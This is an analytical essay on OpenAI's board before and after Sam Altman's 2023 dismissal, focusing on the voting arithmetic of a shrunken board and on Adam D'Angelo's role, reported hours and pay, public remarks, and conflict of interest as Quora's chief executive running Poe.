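Removing a director would have been another way to break a tie. Brockman testified that he had supported removing D'Angelo, or at least having him recuse himself from some matters, after Quora launched a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT. He had also supported removing Toner. If either had left, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could have formed a majority of the remaining five directors.

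Altman tried to remove Toner from the board in autumn 2023. He objected to a research paper she had co-written, which he thought criticised OpenAI's safety work while praising Anthropic's. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove a colleague without warning, which required four votes on a board of six. According to *OpenAI #12*, Zvi's blog post on Hagey's reporting, Altman falsely told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave. McCauley would have been the fourth vote. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) partly supports this account, reporting that Altman offered during talks about his return to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views.

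### What a board of six changed

When the board shrank from nine directors to six, the number of votes needed for a majority fell from five to four. The number of directors from outside OpenAI's staff fell from six to three. These were D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, whom Sutskever identified as the independent directors in his sworn testimony (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). Under the 2019 rules, no more than two of the six directors could hold stakes in the for-profit.

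This made D'Angelo's vote much more important. Previously, the other outsiders had five of the nine votes, a majority without him. Now, even if all three outsiders voted together, they needed one of the staff directors to pass anything. Semafor wrote in November 2023 that it was unclear whether the vote to dismiss Altman was unanimous. If neither Altman nor Brockman voted for it, the other four directors all had to, so D'Angelo could have blocked it by withholding his vote.

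Loeber argued that the dismissal would have been less likely if Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd, "or even just one of them", had still been on the board. The vote count supports this only in part, assuming that D'Angelo, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had all voted as they did and that anyone who stayed had voted against them.

| Departed directors who stay | Board size | Majority | Do four votes pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
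| None | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| One | 7 | 4 | Yes |
| Two | 8 | 5 | No, a tie |
| Three | 9 | 5 | No |

The four would therefore still have outvoted one extra opponent, but two extra opponents would have prevented the dismissal. The four could also have kept a single extra director out of their plans, as they did with Brockman, whom they did not invite to the meeting.

Semafor suggested that Hoffman had enough stature to talk the other directors out of firing Altman, and he had experience handling disputes among managers. He might also have broken the deadlock over new directors months earlier. If Sutskever was then siding with Altman on appointments, Hoffman would have given Altman's side a fourth vote out of seven, enough to elect directors who supported Altman.

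Zilis is a weaker example. Zvi counts five of the nine directors, not including Sutskever, as loyal to Altman, and describes the three who left as Altman's allies. But Zilis testified that several incidents while she was on the board had made her worry about Altman's candour, so she might have joined the four directors who voted to remove him. Much less is known about what Hurd thought of Altman.

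The timing of Sutskever's concerns fits Loeber's broader point. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported Sutskever's testimony that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote. At the start of that year, the board had nine members and he would have needed four colleagues to agree with him. By June he needed three. The departures made it much easier for him to act on concerns he already had. Loeber's argument is convincing for the three exits combined and at least plausible for Hoffman's alone.

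On 17 November 2023, D'Angelo and three other directors voted to dismiss Altman. D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep a seat on the board formed after Altman's return.

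## What the record shows of D'Angelo's own role

D'Angelo had been a director for more than five and a half years when he voted to dismiss Altman. The only regular record of his work in that time is a line in OpenAI's yearly tax returns listing his hours and pay.

### Three hours a week

For 2018, OpenAI reported that D'Angelo worked three hours a week for the nonprofit and two for related organisations, according to the form data on Siviq. For 2020, 2022 and 2023, it reported three hours a week for the nonprofit and none for related organisations. ProPublica lists his pay for every year but not his hours, which is why dashes appear below.

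| Year | Weekly hours, nonprofit | Weekly hours, related organisations | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 2 | None |
| 2019 | – | – | None |
| 2020 | 3 | 0 | None |
| 2021 | – | – | None |
| 2022 | 3 | 0 | None |
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | None |
| 2024 | – | – | $140,000 |

Three hours a week comes to about 156 hours a year, or four working weeks. But the figure is an average that OpenAI itself supplied for the form, and it looks like a standard entry. For 2018, OpenAI reported three hours each for Musk, who left in February, for D'Angelo, who arrived in April, and for Yoon, who arrived in September. For 2023, it reported three hours for each of the eight directors from outside its staff, including Hoffman, who left early in the year, and two who joined only in November.

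The number of hours therefore can't show whether D'Angelo did more or less than his colleagues. But OpenAI did give a different number for Zilis, ten hours in 2020, so it presumably saw nothing unusual in D'Angelo's workload.

The two extra hours in 2018 are harder to explain. OpenAI was planning its for-profit company that year, and D'Angelo may have helped. However, in the same data, Brockman and Sutskever have no hours for related organisations, while Altman has five and Yoon has twenty. It would be strange if Yoon, an unpaid outsider, had spent half of each working week on the project and Brockman had spent none, so the entries may be wrong.

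D'Angelo had at least one chance to correct such errors. OpenAI stated on the 2020 return that it had given every director a full copy before filing it, though few directors would check the hours reported for them.

D'Angelo went unpaid for years in which OpenAI paid two other outsiders, Zilis and Hurd, and he drew no income from OpenAI when he voted on Altman's job. His $140,000 for 2024 came from related organisations. Bret Taylor, the new chair, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, another new director, received the same amount, so it looks like an ordinary fee.

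D'Angelo may have done some of his work on committees. As an unpaid outsider, he was an obvious candidate for the finance committee that approved the 2018 tax return or the committee that set executive pay, but OpenAI did not name the members of either. OpenAI said on its 2020 return that it did not record committee meetings as they happened, but that answer may mean only that no committee could act for the full board.

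### His public remarks

When D'Angelo joined the board in April 2018, he said that work on AI "with safety in mind" was important and under-appreciated. This is the only dated remark he made about OpenAI in his first years on the board that has come to light. He may well have made others, on Quora or elsewhere, but there is little sign of them in accounts of the board.

D'Angelo spoke more openly from 2023. That January he told Forbes that he saw no outcome in which OpenAI became one of the five biggest technology companies. He counted its capped-profit structure and nonprofit control among its strengths, and hoped it could do more good than another corporation of that size. OpenAI's valuation by spring 2026 makes his prediction about its size look much less likely to hold than it did then.

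In May 2023 D'Angelo signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sutskever signed it too, as did Altman, whom D'Angelo later voted to dismiss as chief executive, so the signature does not distinguish D'Angelo's position from Altman's.

In October 2023, when Quora began paying people who build chatbots for Poe, D'Angelo wrote that this should spread access to AI faster. He also hoped it would help smaller research groups earn enough to train bigger models. Some of those groups would have competed with OpenAI. He seems to have taken the risk of extinction seriously while wanting AI to spread quickly. It is hard to tell from these views how he voted on any question before the board.

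### What the directors were told

Several of D'Angelo's former colleagues have complained that OpenAI's management did not keep them informed. The best-known complaint came from Toner in late May 2024, in her first extensive interview since Altman's dismissal. Fortune (2024) reported that she accused him of repeated dishonesty. She said the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. McCauley and Zilis have also complained that they learned of the release late.

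Toner also complained that Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which OpenAI had launched in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, even though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. She said he had also given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes several times.

Keach Hagey gives examples in *The Optimist*. In late 2022, she writes, Altman told the directors that the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that it had approved only one. The independent directors also learned by chance that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. An employee stopped one of them to mention it as the director was leaving a six-hour board meeting where nobody had brought up the test. In the summer of 2023,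 a director got the first hint of trouble with the Startup Fund from a conversation at a dinner party.

These stories fit OpenAI's tax returns, in which it reported having no written whistleblower policy for 2020 and having one for 2023. For at least part of D'Angelo's tenure, then, employees had no written procedure for taking a concern past management, and they may have had no better way to do so than a chance meeting in a hallway.

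Within days of Toner's interview, Altman said he strongly disagreed with her recollection. Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the dismissal, replied in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. OpenAI said that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the quickest way to start, that the arrangement was temporary, and that he had no financial interest in it. It took the fund out of his name in spring 2024.

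The first reply explains why management might not have thought ChatGPT worth announcing to the board, but Taylor and Summers did not claim that anyone had announced it. OpenAI conceded that Altman owned the fund and disputed only that he gained from it. The former directors' basic facts are therefore fairly well supported on both points, but it is much harder to establish whether Altman meant to mislead them.

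It is also hard to say how far any of this applies to D'Angelo. When Toner said that "the board" did not know about ChatGPT, she presumably meant the outside directors, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were among the nine members. She could speak with certainty only for herself, and D'Angelo could have heard about ChatGPT privately, as he had known Altman for years and ran a company that built on OpenAI's models. Hagey's account of the GPT-4 test comes closest to including him, since he was one of the independent directors, but she does not identify which of them the employee stopped.

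Sutskever's testimony is the clearest evidence of D'Angelo's own actions. Sutskever testified that the independent directors asked him to write the autumn 2023 memo setting out his concerns about Altman, and that he sent it only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. By then D'Angelo was helping to gather evidence about Altman. The testimony does not establish when D'Angelo's doubts began, or whether ChatGPT, the fund or the safety approvals had anything to do with them.

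D'Angelo's own account is missing from the record, and no deposition, message or exhibit of his from the 2026 trial has come to light. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events around Altman's dismissal and interviewed members of the earlier board, presumably including D'Angelo, but OpenAI published only a summary. In it, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or finances.

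D'Angelo's silence is a loss because he is the only person who has served on the board without a break since 2018. Inside Philanthropy describes him as its longest-serving director, which is right only because Altman, who joined earlier, was off the board for about four months after his dismissal. D'Angelo was a director during both the period the former directors complain about and the new board's response to them. Taylor and Summers, who wrote that response, were not yet directors when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

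### Quora as customer and competitor

Quora launched Poe in December 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT came out. A user of Poe picks a chatbot and types a question, Poe passes it to a model made by OpenAI, Anthropic or another company, and Quora pays the model's maker. This made Quora a customer of OpenAI and also a competitor, because people could use the same OpenAI model through either Poe or ChatGPT. In 2023 a subscription cost $19.99 a month for Poe and $20 for ChatGPT.

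D'Angelo was Quora's chief executive throughout this period. Quora would gain if OpenAI charged developers less or gave them new models sooner. It would also gain if ChatGPT improved slowly, or if Anthropic's models caught up, since Quora's Poe service sold access to Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's. A director of OpenAI could expect to see its plans and finances and to vote on matters that affected them.

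D'Angelo did not hide that he was working on Poe while serving on OpenAI's board. *OpenAI's board needs to say something* (2023) recounts running into him earlier that year at an AI conference in San Francisco. He had come to talk about Poe, his "pet project", but the writer was more interested in OpenAI's board, which had just lost Hoffman and Zilis.

The day after the dismissal, Loeber argued that the overlap was too great and that D'Angelo should have resigned when he began working on Poe. Hoffman had left over what Loeber called potential and indirect conflicts through his investments, whereas D'Angelo was running the business in question and appeared to be spending all his time on it.

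The comparison with Hoffman is weaker than it looks because it leaves out Inflection, which also gave Hoffman a direct conflict. Quora mostly resold other companies' models and brought OpenAI revenue. Still, D'Angelo ran Quora day to day, and it is hard to see why he could stay on the board if Hoffman's position was untenable.

Altman defended D'Angelo on X on 29 November 2023. According to TechPlugged's *Microsoft joins the OpenAI board as Sam Altman returns as CEO*, he wrote that Quora was a big customer, that having a customer on the board was useful, and that D'Angelo had been clear about the potential conflict and had offered to leave if necessary. TechPlugged is a weak source that appears to reword other outlets' reporting, but its account matches Altman's post in substance. Altman also said in the post that D'Angelo had recused himself when appropriate.

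Altman's account of the disclosure is fairly credible, although he had a reason to be generous. In a message that OpenAI published the same day, he named D'Angelo as one of the three members of the new board, and doubts about D'Angelo would have been doubts about the settlement that brought Altman back. But D'Angelo had voted to dismiss him only twelve days earlier, so Altman would have had little reason to protect D'Angelo if he had concealed his work on Poe.

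That does not fully answer Loeber, because a conflict can be completely disclosed and still be too large to manage. Altman's point about customers also fits this board poorly. Companies sometimes put customers on their boards, but OpenAI's directors were supposed to represent humanity, and Quora could have given feedback on the product without a vote on who ran OpenAI.

Altman's account also fits poorly with Brockman's testimony that he wanted D'Angelo removed or recused. Both men may be right. D'Angelo could, for example, have stepped aside on Quora's own contracts but stayed for discussions of ChatGPT that Brockman thought he should not hear. But if D'Angelo had offered to leave, it is unclear why nobody accepted. Perhaps his offer depended on the board's agreement, and Toner and McCauley had good reason to refuse because they would have been left as the only outsiders.

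OpenAI's conflict policy would not have helped much. In its 2018 and 2021 returns, OpenAI described little more than a yearly reminder, from the chief operating officer in 2018 and the secretary in 2021. Chris Clark held the relevant post both times, so a member of staff was reminding the people who oversaw his employer. OpenAI did not explain in either return who decided whether a director had to leave the room. Poe should appear in D'Angelo's annual disclosures, which are not public.

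Some people suspected that D'Angelo's interest in Poe led to the dismissal itself. On 6 November 2023, eleven days before the vote, OpenAI announced tools for building and sharing customised versions of ChatGPT, much like the bots on Poe. The timing is suggestive, but there is no evidence that the announcement influenced D'Angelo. Loeber wrote that he was not accusing anyone of acting on a conflict of interest. Dismissing Altman was also an unreliable way to help Poe, since OpenAI would have kept its products and engineers. OpenAI was also one of Quora's main suppliers, and turmoil could have disrupted it.

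The remedies that Brockman and Loeber had in mind would have affected that vote differently. If D'Angelo had stayed on the board but recused himself, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley would have had three of six votes, one short of a majority. If he had resigned and not been replaced, the three would have been a majority of the remaining five. That assumes they would have voted the same way without him, and that Altman's side would not have used the smaller board to remove Toner first.

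### Independent on paper

D'Angelo was still independent by OpenAI's own standards. He was not an employee, no public document shows that he held a stake in the for-profit, and the 2019 voting rules did not cover his work at Quora.

The tax definition covers some business dealings, but a director's company can easily fall outside it. On the 2022 return, OpenAI had to state whether it had done business with a director, a director's family, or a company in which such people held more than 35 per cent. Quora is privately held, and D'Angelo's share is not public. If his share was below that level, Quora's payments to OpenAI would not have counted against him, however large they were.

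Stock exchanges have stricter rules. On the New York Stock Exchange, a director is not independent if he works for a business that pays the listed company more than $1 million a year or 2 per cent of the business's own revenue, whichever is greater. OpenAI was not listed, so the rule did not apply to it. But if Quora was as big a customer as Altman suggested, D'Angelo might well have failed the test.

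D'Angelo passed the tax authority's test of independence. At the end of 2023 the board had three voting members, D'Angelo, Taylor and Summers, and OpenAI reported all three as independent.
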